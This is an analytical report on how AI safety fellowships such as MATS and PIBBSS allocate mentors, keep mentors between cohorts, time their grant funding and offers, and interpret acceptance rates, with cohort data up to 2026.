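| D, interpretability | 7 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E, governance | 6 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F, agent foundations | 5.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Filling places in order of score raises the cut-off from 5.5 to 7.5. Three mentors lose their streams, and three of the five research areas are lost. If the organiser gives every mentor the minimum and the two spare places to A, all six mentors stay. The average fellow then has a mentor with a score of 7.8 instead of 8.25, which seems a small drop for keeping three research areas. The drop would be larger if the scores were further apart. Giving every mentor the minimum also leaves four of the six streams with a single fellow, who has nobody to work alongside, and C with only a third of the fellows planned.

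The minimums add up to eight, so an organiser who is sure of eight places can guarantee each mentor their minimum before the budget is settled and say that any further places depend on funding. MATS asks its advisors for both numbers, but doesn't report making offers of this kind.

It is harder to say which areas would lose out. MATS used the 5 to 7 band to add variety, so a higher cut-off would probably affect less common kinds of research first. But dropping them wouldn't free many places. In Winter 2024-25, the governance and agency mentors had only 18 fellows between them, so an organiser who needed to cut 20 places could drop both areas and still have two more to cut.

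Small funders with a narrow interest can protect a research area that the main budget would otherwise drop. MATS records $68,294 from the Cooperative AI Foundation in January 2025, roughly the cost of two extra places that summer. MATS doesn't say whether the foundation restricted the money to cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work together and with people. If it did, cuts to other funding would not have affected those two places.

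### Whether outsiders can judge the choices

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which its staff choose advisors, who help choose mentors, who choose fellows. It published the procedure partly so that potential funders could trust the results without seeing what advisors had said about individual applicants. It disclosed the advisors' fields and types of employer, but not their names.

Commenting on MATS's account, a reader objected that outsiders learn almost nothing from such totals, because an advisor's interest in AI control or past work at an AI company doesn't show whether that person has good judgment. The reader wanted names, so that somebody would be accountable. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors anonymity, as in peer review, so that they could be frank without fear of reprisals. The reader suggested letting advisors choose whether to go public, and pointed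 out that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors; the other two had asked to stay anonymous. It also named five more who joined for Summer 2025.

The advisors' names were useful, and they also revealed a conflict of interest that the totals had hidden. The advisors include Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn, all of whom MATS has advertised as mentors. MATS didn't count advisors' ratings of themselves, but when the number of places is fixed, an advisor who also mentors can still gain fellows by giving a rival a low score. There's no sign that anyone did this, though the temptation grows as the budget shrinks. MATS would have lost some of its best-informed judges if it had left out everyone who mentors.

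Names only partly answer the objection, because outsiders still can't check whether MATS followed its advisors' ratings. MATS could publish how many applicants were in each score band and how many of them it accepted, without revealing anybody's score. That would also show how many highly rated mentors it turns away for lack of money, which is the figure donors would most want when deciding whether to pay for more places.

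### Mentors and research areas in late 2026

By August 2026, MATS was inviting people to mentor in both the Winter and Summer 2027 cohorts. Summer mentors are therefore applying up to ten months ahead, for a cohort that starts around the time MATS's two-year grant runs out. MATS's website doesn't give the number of applicants, so it isn't clear whether the supply of mentors still exceeds the number of places, as it did in 2024.

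MATS has also made it easier to open applications before its list of mentors is complete. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, people now apply first to a track (a broad research area) and choose streams only if they reach the next stage. That gives MATS some extra weeks to confirm mentors.

Pooled streams postpone the decision even further. In the Summer 2026 megastream, MATS planned for dozens of researchers to pitch projects at the start of the program. Fellows would have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences, and would get their assignments from the second week. The organiser only has to settle the size of the whole stream beforehand, and can replace a mentor who drops out with another from the pool. But mentors may prepare a project and get nobody to work on it. This arrangement probably suits a company researcher with a salary and a team better than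 somebody at a small nonprofit who is counting on a fellow's help.

The mix of research is broader than it was in 2024, but harder to measure. MATS now has seven tracks: empirical, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* lists only five for Summer 2026. The empirical track now covers control, oversight and interpretability, so one can't tell from the list of tracks whether interpretability has recovered since Winter 2024-25. MATS also needs people who can judge mentors in the new areas, and the fields it listed for its advisors in 2024 didn't include biosecurity or founding organisations.

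The areas also differ more in cost than they used to. MATS has set a higher computing limit for technical fellows in Winter 2027, so a technical place can cost up to $24,000 more over three months. When money runs short, an organiser who ranks mentors by score alone may cut governance first, even though its lower cost per place is a reason to keep it.

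## Keeping mentors from one cohort to the next

Returning mentors are easier to plan around than new ones, because they know how the program works and the organiser has past fellows' ratings of them. The mentor return rate is the share of one cohort's mentors who mentor again in the next. No AI safety fellowship seems to publish this rate, but MATS has released enough names and totals for outsiders to calculate it for two early cohorts.

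### How many MATS mentors came back

In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues name 15 mentors for the Summer 2023 cohort and say that ten of them had returned from Winter 2022-23. MATS counts 17 mentors for that winter cohort. Six of the 15 are also among the 23 mentors that Rocket and colleagues name for Winter 2023-24.

| Earlier cohort | Next cohort | Mentors in earlier cohort | Mentored again | Return rate |
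| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2022-23 | Summer 2023 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 | 15 | 6 | 40% |

The apparently large drop depends on a few mentors. Two more returning would have raised the second rate to 53%, and two more nearly did return. MATS named eight of the Summer 2023 mentors in its call for applications for Winter 2023-24, but two of them are missing from the final list. MATS was short of money in both Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24, so the two rates can't show how funding affects retention.

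Mentors who miss a cohort sometimes return. In spring 2024, MATS listed both of the missing mentors for the coming summer. One of them, Ethan Perez, was still supervising fellows in autumn 2023, during the Summer 2023 cohort's extension. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which gave the program its original name of SERI MATS, announced Vanessa Kosoy as a mentor for Winter 2022-23. Kosoy wasn't a mentor in Summer 2023 but returned the following winter.

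The lists for later cohorts are incomplete. MATS's spring 2024 page names 24 of the roughly 40 mentors for Summer 2024, and 11 of those 24 had mentored in Winter 2023-24. That autumn, MATS named 34 mentors for Winter 2024-25, including 14 of the 24. Many mentors return, but the return rate can't be calculated from these counts because some of the unnamed mentors may have returned too.

The rate is also less informative now that MATS runs three cohorts a year, because a mentor who supervises every summer but never in autumn would count as a departure each year. A better measure would be the share of mentors who return within twelve months. Counting fellowship places as well as mentors would also help. Neel Nanda supervised 10 of the 63 fellows in Winter 2023-24, while the other 22 named mentors averaged 2.4 each, so replacing Nanda's places would have taken about four mentors with average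 loads.

MATS can usually replace the mentors it loses if it has enough notice. For Summer 2025, it had about twice as many prospective mentors as it used. Retention probably matters more to a program with ten mentors, where three departures could remove a third of the places.

### What mentors say about mentoring again

After its summer 2024 fellowship, which had a dozen fellows, PIBBSS asked mentors whether they would want to mentor again. Eight out of nine answered "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely". Six out of eight rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, and most found mentoring more useful than their typical work. With only nine answers, the true share of willing mentors could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all. PIBBSS doesn't say how many mentors didn't answer, or how many of the eight chose "somewhat likely".

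MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 mentors how likely they were to recommend the program, and the average answer was 8.2 out of 10. Rocket and colleagues report a net promoter score of +37, which is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or below. They don't say how many mentors answered, but the published percentages are consistent with 19 of the 23. If 19 answered, the average without one mentor's score of 2 would be about 8.5. MATS suspected that this score reflected unusual circumstances rather than the quality of the program.

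Fellows were more enthusiastic, with an average of 9.2 and a net promoter score of +74. That isn't surprising, since 95% of surveyed mentors said supervising one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

These answers are weaker evidence than an actual return because saying yes doesn't commit the mentor to anything. PIBBSS's mentors could say they wanted to return without knowing the dates, how many fellows they would have or whether the 2025 fellowship would happen. When PIBBSS published the results, it was still waiting for funding before it could officially open applications. Recommending a program is even weaker evidence that a mentor will return, because a mentor can think highly of MATS and have no time to do it again. Mentors who had a bad experience may also be less likely to fill in the survey.

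The one warning about retention in the MATS survey is that many fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thinks first-time mentors, who made up 16 of the 23, had hoped for more than ten weeks could deliver. Disappointed newcomers might be less likely to return. Only one of the five new mentors in Summer 2023 came back the next winter, compared with five of the ten who had already returned once. The gap was smaller after Winter 2023-24, when at least 7 of the 16 newcomers and 4 of the 7 experienced mentors were on the list for the next summer. These groups are too small to settle whether newcomers are less likely to return.

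### What mentors lose when staff leave

Winter 2023-24 mentors most often reported benefiting from helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. On average, they estimated that they had become 18% better at mentoring. A mentor can get all of these benefits without much help from staff, as long as there are fellows to supervise.

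Research management is different because it depends on particular people. Rocket and colleagues report that the median mentor gained four productive hours from it over the program. This is consistent with the 10% increase in what the median mentor got done if mentors were thinking only about their work for MATS. The median fellow reported two hours a week of contact with their mentor, so a mentor with two or three fellows would spend 40 to 60 hours on them over ten weeks, and 10% of that is 4 to 6 hours. Ten percent of ten forty-hour weeks would be 40 hours. The research manager therefore probably made mentors about 10% more productive at mentoring, rather than in all their work.

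The median valuation of $3,000 is $750 for each hour gained, so mentors either valued their time very highly or valued something besides time. One mentor liked having a second source of updates in case a fellow was holding something back. An organiser can't easily replace that with a better form or a longer handbook.

If staff contracts lapse between cohorts, the organiser could later raise the money for fellows and still have nobody to do research management. Mentors said they could have provided some of its value themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time, so fellows would lose some of that support.

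Hiring a replacement wouldn't fully make up for losing a research manager. Every mentor who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, and all but one, whose manager had already left the role, wanted the same person. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that more research experience would help the manager do the job better, and a replacement hired in a hurry may well have less. The organiser also loses the old manager's knowledge of the mentors, which MATS used when dividing places among returning mentors.

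In answers to a hypothetical question, mentors and fellows together valued one cohort's research management at about $184,000. An organiser could compare this figure with the cost of keeping research managers on the payroll until the next cohort. MATS has less of a gap to cover, because its research managers also support fellows on extensions and its cohorts now overlap. A program that runs once a year has a larger gap to cover. PIBBSS hired a dedicated program director for 2024, and the change was well received, but keeping someone in that role from September until the next summer takes about nine months' pay.

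### Why mentors leave

No public account identifies a mentor who left a fellowship because its funding was uncertain. This may still happen, but mentors also leave for other reasons, and a return rate alone doesn't show why they left.

A new job can take away a mentor's free time, and a new employer may restrict outside supervision. But a mentor who changes jobs doesn't always leave the fellowship. MATS listed Owain Evans at Oxford for Summer 2024 and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for the following winter. No fellowship reports how many mentors it has lost because of an employer's rules.

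The evidence that programs compete for mentors is stronger. Some Winter 2023-24 mentors told MATS that they would otherwise have mentored for another program. Constellation was running its Astra fellowship and a visiting researchers program in Berkeley at the same time. Late funding could make competition worse, because the program that confirms its places first can sign up mentors who might have preferred the other one. To the organiser, this would look like losing a mentor to a competitor, even if an earlier grant would have kept that mentor.

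Sometimes the program doesn't want a mentor back. MATS's shift away from interpretability after Winter 2023-24, for example, meant it would need fewer interpretability mentors or would give them fewer fellows. A program may also choose a lower return rate because it wants new research areas or thinks a mentor did poorly. When money is short, a smaller cohort may not have a place for a mentor whom the program would have included in a larger one.

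An organiser can separate most of these cases by recording whom it invited. Suppose a program had 20 mentors and invited 16 of them back, and 10 accepted. Its return rate is 50% of all mentors, but 63% of those it invited. If it also asks the six who declined what their main reason was and whether an earlier confirmation would have changed their answer, it will know more about the effect of funding than any fellowship has published.

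Mentors can also withdraw after accepting. Three streams dropped out before or during the Summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's analysis of fellow selection (MATS, 2026). Because one stream can have several mentors, this count doesn't give the share of the cohort's 100 mentors who withdrew. It also doesn't measure how many mentors return for another cohort.

### What an organiser can offer

Recruiting mentors for two cohorts at once, as MATS has done for Winter and Summer 2027, lets a researcher who is busy in one season plan for the other. On MATS's current schedule, mentors who skip the winter cohort wait less than five months for another chance. However, the offer still depends on funding.

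Fixed dates don't suit every mentor, even with three cohorts a year. In an earlier forum comment, MATS described letting a minority of mentors start with its autumn and spring cohorts, which at the time were mostly extensions of the main cohorts. Their fellows may have had less contact with other new fellows, which MATS considers an important part of the program. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a strong mentor, but it would be harder to justify for most of a cohort.

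Smaller streams also make it easier for mentors to agree to another cohort. MATS let mentors cap their own number of fellows in both 2023 cohorts, and it had only 1.2 fellows per mentor in Summer 2026, but it hasn't said that it did either to improve retention. Small streams matter more when extensions are longer. If 75% of fellows continue for at least six months, a mentor who takes two in June will still have an average of 1.5 when the winter cohort starts in January. Taking two new fellows would bring the average to 3.5, and taking one would bring it to 2.5.

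Shared supervision protects fellows if a mentor leaves. In the Summer 2026 megastream, MATS gave each project a primary mentor and allowed others to join as co-mentors, some of them as involved as the primary mentor. A co-mentor who already attends the meetings can take over a project more easily than a replacement from outside. Shared supervision is harder to arrange for a mentor who works alone in a small field.

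Few programs seem to give mentors a firm date for hearing about funding. PIBBSS told people interested in its 2025 fellowship that it would announce the opening once it had confirmed funding, but gave no date. Meanwhile, it used an interest form to ask which research areas people wanted, so that it could approach suitable mentors and funders in time. This kept the program in touch with people, but did little to help a mentor with another offer plan.

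An invented example shows why the timing of funding matters. A mentor values supervising two fellows in the organiser's program at 10 and a firm offer from another program at 7. The organiser has a 60% chance of getting enough money for both fellows, and otherwise can afford none. If the mentor must answer the other program before the organiser's funding is known, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the mentor takes the other offer despite preferring the organiser's program.

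The organiser could guarantee one fellow and make the second depend on the grant. Staying would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4, so the mentor would stay. Alternatively, the organiser could give a final answer before the other program's deadline. The mentor would get two fellows if the money came and take the other offer if it didn't, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7, or 8.8. The early answer is slightly better for the mentor and requires no reserve, but the funder has to decide in time. If the funder can't, the organiser needs a reserve to cover the guaranteed fellow, about $40,800 at the price MATS quoted for 2026.

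## Setting application dates and making offers

Applicants, like mentors, often have to respond to another offer, and some need to get a visa or give notice at a job. The organiser therefore has to send offers well before the program starts, and has to know the budget before sending them.

### Working backwards from a June start

For Summer 2026, MATS took applications from December 16 to January 18 and scheduled its decisions for mid-March through early April. With a June start, fellows had roughly eight to eleven weeks between offer and arrival. The table works backwards from that start, and its last column is inferred from the order of the steps.

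| When | What happens | What new money can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Fellows start | Computing budgets and extensions |
| April and May | Fellows get visas, give notice and move; staff assign housing | Places for people on a waitlist |
| Mid-March to early April | MATS sends offers | The number of ordinary offers |
| Late January through March | Staff and mentors evaluate applicants | The number of places for each mentor |
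| December 16 to January 18 | People apply | The list of mentors |
| Before December 16 | MATS recruits mentors | The whole cohort |

Without a waitlist, a grant has to arrive by early April to change the number of places, and mid-March is safer. MATS currently matches mentors with applicants using both sides' rankings, and it can't run the match properly without knowing how many places each mentor has. Money that arrives after the match can pay for the next person on a mentor's list, but MATS couldn't redo the match without withdrawing offers.

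Organisers need to start even earlier to allow for the funder's review. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months, and a complex or multi-year one usually takes four to six. Approval by senior staff often takes another week or two. For an answer by March 15, a three-month investigation would need to start around December 1, before applications opened, and a six-month one around September 1. Renewals are sometimes quicker.

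These times begin when somebody starts investigating an application. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, asked why good organisations still lacked money. A staff member replied under the post that some were in the queue for renewed or expanded funding, and nobody was free to look at them "anytime soon". An organiser who applies on time can therefore still get a late answer.

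Smaller programs may be able to apply for funding through an open call. In its 2025 call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy promised most decisions within eight weeks. MATS's 2026 fellowship applications closed on January 18. An organiser on the same calendar who applied for funding that day would have heard by March 15 if the funder met the eight-week target.

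### Approval matters more than payment

Organisers can make firm offers before the grant money arrives. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of its conditionally approved grants have gone through, although it can't legally guarantee a grant until a partner foundation has finished its own checks. Most of the exceptions were cancelled or postponed at the recipient's request. In 2024, the median wait for payment after conditional approval was 22 days for US nonprofits and 40 days for nonprofits elsewhere. Delaying offers by 22 days would take up about three of the eight to eleven weeks that fellows have to prepare, to avoid a less than 1 in 200 chance that the grant doesn't go through.

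Two of the funder's rules still make the gap awkward. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient Giving asks recipients not to discuss a grant publicly until it has paid them, though they may tell trusted colleagues. Applicants may therefore not know about funding that the organiser already expects. The grant also doesn't cover spending before its effective date, which is normally the day the last party signs. If the organiser pays a housing deposit in April and the parties sign in May, the deposit has to come from other money unless the grant sets an earlier effective date.

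### How much notice programs give

The planned calendars of several programs differ widely. Pivotal (2025) runs a nine-week fellowship in London and is included for comparison.

| Program | Deadline | Offers | Start | Deadline to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS Summer 2023 | May 7 | Mid- to late May | July 3 (research phase) | 8 weeks |
| MATS Summer 2024 | April 7, after an extension | Late April | June 17 | 10 weeks |
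| PIBBSS 2025 | January 26 | – | Early June | About 18 weeks |
| Pivotal, summer 2025 | April 9 | – | June 30 | 12 weeks |
| MATS Summer 2026 | January 18 | Mid-March to early April | June | About 19 weeks |
| MATS Winter 2027 | September 6 | Early to mid-November | January 19 | 19 weeks |

MATS has roughly doubled the time between its application deadline and the program's start since 2024. It ran the two earlier summers on grants for one or two cohorts and Summer 2026 on its two-year grant, which is consistent with longer grants letting organisers make offers earlier. But MATS's evaluation now includes reference checks, coding tests and interviews, which take time regardless of funding. A drawback of the longer calendar is that an organiser who closes applications in January needs to know the budget months before one who closes them in April.

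### When the money for Summer 2024 was certain

MATS's *Program Overview* schedules Summer 2024 offers for late April. MATS's list of gifts shows $500,000 on June 3 and $3 million on June 11, six days before the research phase began. From those dates alone, it looks as if the cohort nearly started before its funding arrived.

The promise almost certainly came earlier. The $500,000 was from BERI, which had held MATS's money before MATS incorporated, so it may have been a transfer of an older grant. The $3 million was from Open Philanthropy, which said in spring 2024 that it typically paid grants around a month after conditionally approving them. That would put its conditional approval in about the second week of May.

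Kidd's announcement that Summer 2024 needed no more money points to the same weeks. Manifund shows only a post's age, and Kidd's profile page listed the announcement as eight months old in January 2025 and eleven months old in April 2025. Both ages fit early or mid-May 2024.

MATS probably got its answer on funding about a month before the program began, but after the planned date for offers. However, Kidd may have known before posting, and the two-week deadline extension may have pushed offers into May. If MATS did send offers in April, it must have relied on money in hand or informal assurances. It could also have sent some in April and more in May, which would help explain why the cohort was larger than it expected, though this is a guess from the totals.

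MATS waited between 53 and 83 days after the award for the first payment of its two-year grant.

### The PIBBSS grants of spring 2025

The award date for the 2025 PIBBSS fellowship is uncertain. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* gives April for the three grants, while Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* gives May. The fellowship started in early June, so PIBBSS would have had at most two months' notice, and perhaps only days.

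But PIBBSS was already taking applications by January 9 and called the fellowship "fully-funded". If it kept to its plan of opening applications only after confirming funding, it had some kind of promise about three months before the earlier of the two award dates. It may instead have had other money, or a promise covering only part of the program, with the rest following in spring. Award dates are therefore poor evidence that a program recruited people without knowing whether it could pay them.

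### Ways to postpone a promise

An organiser who must send offers before the budget is final can make some of them conditional on funding. A useful conditional offer includes the date of the funding decision and what will happen if the funding is refused. The candidate then bears the uncertainty but at least knows about it.

Conditional offers work best when they cover only the places whose funding is uncertain. Suppose an organiser has money for 40 places on March 15 and expects a decision on 20 more on April 20. Holding all 60 offers until then would give the 40 people whose places were already funded five fewer weeks to prepare. If the organiser instead makes 40 firm offers and 20 conditional ones on March 15, only 20 people have to wait for the funding decision.

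An organiser promises nothing to applicants on a waitlist, so little is lost if the money doesn't come. But a waitlist becomes less useful as the start date approaches, which matters when deciding how many places to promise. Someone who could accept an offer in March may be unable to move by June if the offer comes in mid-May.

Staged admission postpones the decision until after the program has begun. For Summer 2023, MATS planned four weeks of online training in June, first at 10 hours a week and then at 40, before the research phase started on July 3. Participants would move on to research "by default".

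A reader of the announcement asked how likely fellows were to be dropped after training. The reader had heard that many people in earlier cohorts found out only near the end of training that they hadn't got into the research phase, when they had already kept their summer free and had few other options. A reply said that the decision was up to mentors and that only two, Neel Nanda and a mentor called John, were planning to cut numbers. Nanda would probably take more people for training than for research, and John's fellows would need a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to continue. A second reply corrected this, saying that John's fellows had needed outside grants only for the four-month extension. The reader then conceded that the impression might have come from Nanda's previous stream, which was said to be unusually harsh.

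The complaint was hearsay, and the reader partly withdrew it, but it was largely right about Nanda's stream. The following winter, about three-quarters of Nanda's 39 trainees didn't continue in that stream. Trainees could accept this form of selection if they knew the odds, but the words "by default" hid the odds. The confusion over John's fellows shows that even people answering questions about the program weren't sure which stage depended on outside money.

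The money for that cohort may also have arrived late. Longterm Wiki dates a $1,240,840 grant for it to June 2023, the month training began, though the funder may again have promised the money earlier. An organiser could use a training phase to wait for a grant, but hiding the funding risk from trainees would be a mistake, because those who miss out would reasonably take the result as a judgment on their work.

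MATS later cut back the training. It planned two weeks for most streams in Winter 2023-24, and the Summer 2024 calendar goes straight from selection to research. Applicants accepted for that summer could count on the full ten weeks.

The extension was still uncertain in 2024. It was due to begin on September 9, seventeen days after the research phase ended, and MATS said that fellows with money from the Long-Term Future Fund would continue if their mentors' reviews allowed it. A fellow still waiting for a grant decision could have finished the research phase in August without knowing whether to leave. Good Ventures lists a separate Open Philanthropy grant, dated October, for an extension for up to ten mentors and fellows. If that grant was for the autumn 2024 extension, Open Philanthropy awarded it after the extension had started.

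For Summer 2026, MATS based extension decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the first twelve weeks. Fellows still don't know at the start whether they will stay, but the decision now depends on their own research instead of a second funder.

### Who can't wait for a late answer

International candidates have the least room for delay. About half of MATS fellows are international, although some work from London or remotely and may not need an American visa. In a comment on the Summer 2023 call, an applicant said they had gone to an interview for a visitor visa and been told to submit papers for a J-1, the American exchange visa, which they couldn't do without a form from the MATS organisers. That year's calendar left five to seven weeks between an offer and the research phase, and correcting a mistake like this could take up much of that time.

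People with jobs can start quickly once they have given notice, but few can afford to resign for a place that depends on a grant. Good candidates are more likely to have another offer, which they have to answer by the other employer's deadline. An organiser who sends all offers late may still fill every place, but with more people who live nearby and have no other plans.

It is hard to say how many people programs lose this way. MATS reports the numbers of applicants and funded places in its updates to donors on Manifund, but not the number of declined offers. An organiser could record the date of each offer, whether the candidate accepted, and the main reason for any refusal. A sharp rise in refusals among people who got their offers after mid-April, for example, would be direct evidence that programs lose candidates when grants arrive late.

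Waiting is harder for applicants who hear nothing. When a forum user called bruce shared Astra's call for applications, the only comment came from someone who had taken the coding test and received no reply. The commenter asked whether the program was answering in batches or had already rejected everyone still waiting. This is one person's worry, but preventing it takes very little effort. MATS now gives everyone who reaches its second stage a dashboard showing the status of their application. An organiser waiting for a grant could use a similar dashboard to post the date of the funding decision.

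The organiser can also decide who waits, at no extra cost. When two candidates are about equally good, the firm offer should go to the one who needs a visa or must give notice at a job, and the conditional offer to the one who can move quickly.

### What it costs to miss one deadline

A program that starts cohorts more often can use a late grant sooner. When MATS ran two cohorts a year, a grant that arrived too late for the cohort starting on June 17, 2024 could not pay for new fellows until the next one started on January 6, 2025, 29 weeks later. In 2026, the MATS autumn cohort started on September 28, about 17 weeks after the beginning of June. Its application deadline was June 7, so a grant that arrived in late April, too late for Summer 2026 offers, could still have shaped the whole autumn cohort. For a program that runs once a year, like the PIBBSS summer fellowship, the wait is a full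 year.

Candidates benefit too, because somebody turned down or waitlisted in early April had two months to apply for the autumn. Returning applicants can now start from their earlier MATS form, but they still have to go through selection again. An organiser could let people who missed out only for lack of money skip this and keep their place in the ranking for the next cohort, provided the same mentor was taking part.

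Candidates can also join other fellowships. Astra's deadline of May 3 fell about a month after MATS's last scheduled decisions for Summer 2026, so people whom MATS had rejected could still apply. But Astra lasts five months, and MATS's current schedule never leaves more than 19 weeks between starts. Anyone who takes an Astra place will therefore miss at least one MATS start, and may have a permanent job by the next. With three cohorts a year, a late grant disrupts MATS's budget plans less than it used to, but MATS can still lose the particular person it wanted.

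If MATS sends its Summer 2027 offers at the same time of year as in 2026, it will need to know how many places it can offer by mid-March 2027. To approve a new multi-year grant by then, Coefficient Giving would normally need to start investigating between early September and early November 2026.

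## Selecting fellows and reading the acceptance rate

A fellowship's acceptance rate depends on how many places it can fund, so it is an awkward measure of how good the fellows are, although organisers sometimes use it that way. When Kidd asked donors on Manifund for more money for Summer 2024, he compared MATS's expected acceptance rate with MIT's admissions rate.

### Places and applications

The acceptance rate is the number of places or offers divided by the number of completed applications. It falls if the program loses places or if more people apply. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for the last five rows of the table. The two earlier counts come from Rocket and colleagues. The rates use places filled, except where the table gives expected places or offers.

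| Cohort | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13.0% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 14.7% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 7.6% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 878 | 80 expected, 77 filled | 9.1% expected, 8.8% filled |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

MATS planned for about ten fewer fellows in Winter 2024-25 than it had in Summer 2024. That alone would have lowered the acceptance rate from 7.6% to 6.8%, but 306 fewer people applied, so the expected rate rose to 9.1%. Between Winter 2023-24 and Summer 2026, MATS doubled its places, but its acceptance rate fell by more than half because applications grew fivefold.

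Each winter cohort drew fewer applicants than the previous summer's, by 7%, 26% and 11%, perhaps because students are freer in summer. An organiser who compares a winter's acceptance rate with the previous summer's could easily mistake a seasonal difference for an effect of funding.

The length of the application form also affects the acceptance rate. For Summer 2026, MATS shortened its first form so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. In Winter 2023-24, Nanda had asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem. A short form attracts people who wouldn't have spent ten hours on an application that was unlikely to succeed, which lowers the acceptance rate without making it harder for a strong candidate to get in. With the previous summer's 1,454 applicants, 126 offers would have meant an acceptance rate of 8.7%. MATS was also offering a longer program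 and more places in 2026, so the shorter form probably explains only some of the growth in applications.

The number of places depends on the size of the stipend as well as total funding. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the lower stipend in Winter 2023-24 let MATS accept about 18 more fellows, without whom the acceptance rate would have been 10.5%. The stipends came from a separate grant, and the same sum pays a third more people at $30 an hour than at $40, so the estimate is plausible if that grant was what limited the cohort.

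A program-wide rate also hides large differences between mentors. In Winter 2023-24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report a range of 0% to 31% for Summer 2023. MATS was short of money that summer, but more money would not have filled the stream with the 0% rate, because its mentor found no applicant good enough.

### Summer 2024 before and after the funding gap closed

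When MATS was short of money for Summer 2024, Kidd expected to accept 3-5% of 1,220 applicants. *Sunishchal Dev*, MATS's profile of a former fellow, reports a final cohort of about 90 fellows with 40 mentors. That is 7.4% of the 1,220 applicants, or 7.6% of the 1,184 completed applications in MATS's later count. With 80 fellows, the low end of MATS's other estimate, the rate would be 6.6% of the 1,220.

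This is the clearest case of funding changing a fellowship's acceptance rate, because people had already applied when the gap closed. The pool stayed almost the same and the rate rose by at least a third. Funding may not explain all of the rise, because Kidd's forecast was rough and some mentors may have asked for more fellows after reading the applications.

If MATS had ranked all 1,220 applicants in a single list, it would have rejected the person in 75th place under the tight budget and accepted the same person once more funding arrived. In practice each mentor chose separately, but the same reasoning applies within each stream. A donor who took a low acceptance rate as a sign of quality would have had to rate the cohort lower after funding it properly.

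The 7.4% is the share of applicants who took part, which can be lower than the share who received offers. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* is by an applicant who chose another opportunity instead. If MATS had needed 100 offers to fill 90 places, the offer rate would have been 8.2%. Organisers who publish a rate should say which one it is, especially in a year when late funding could lead more people to decline.

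### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the most detailed public figures on how a fellowship selects people. It covers Summer 2026 and is part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, dated May 10, 2026. MATS's public pages confirm the cohort size and the general structure of the process, but don't give the number of people at each stage. The totals are consistent, since seven people appear twice among the 2,210 completed applications, which leaves 2,203 people.

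The tables in this analysis are more reliable than its written summaries. For example, the text describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but the table shows that share falling from 44% in Summer 2024 to 35% in Summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
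| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A large language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models graded the remaining applications against set criteria, and MATS used the scores to decide who went on to the mentors. The applicants who advanced chose particular streams. Mentors invited some of them to interviews or work tests, then ranked the ones they wanted.

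The chance of an offer varied by track. It was 6.4% for people who chose the empirical track, 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. People could choose several tracks, so the same offer can count towards more than one of these rates.

The 63 applicants whom mentors ranked but who got no offer went on a waitlist. If MATS had been able to take all 189 ranked applicants, its acceptance rate would have been 8.6%. More money could not have raised the rate further unless mentors had ranked more people. At the $40,800 per place that MATS quoted for 2026, 63 more places would have cost about $2.6 million. However, some mentors may have ranked more people than they had time to supervise, in case their first choices declined, so 63 is an upper limit on the number of applicants MATS turned away for lack of money.

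Cutting offers from 126 to 80 would have lowered the acceptance rate to 3.6% and left 109 ranked applicants on the waitlist.

The earlier an organiser learns of a cut, the less work it wastes. In Summer 2026, about 6.4 people reached mentors for every offer. An organiser who knew before the scoring stage that there would be only 80 offers could keep the same ratio and send mentors about 510 people instead of 804. If the organiser found out in March, mentors would already have spent weeks interviewing people they couldn't take.

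### How MATS calculated the score

For the empirical track, MATS graded each applicant's research skills, machine learning, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. It then discounted research skills according to how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. The multiplier was 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. The final score runs from 0 to 4:

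- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics
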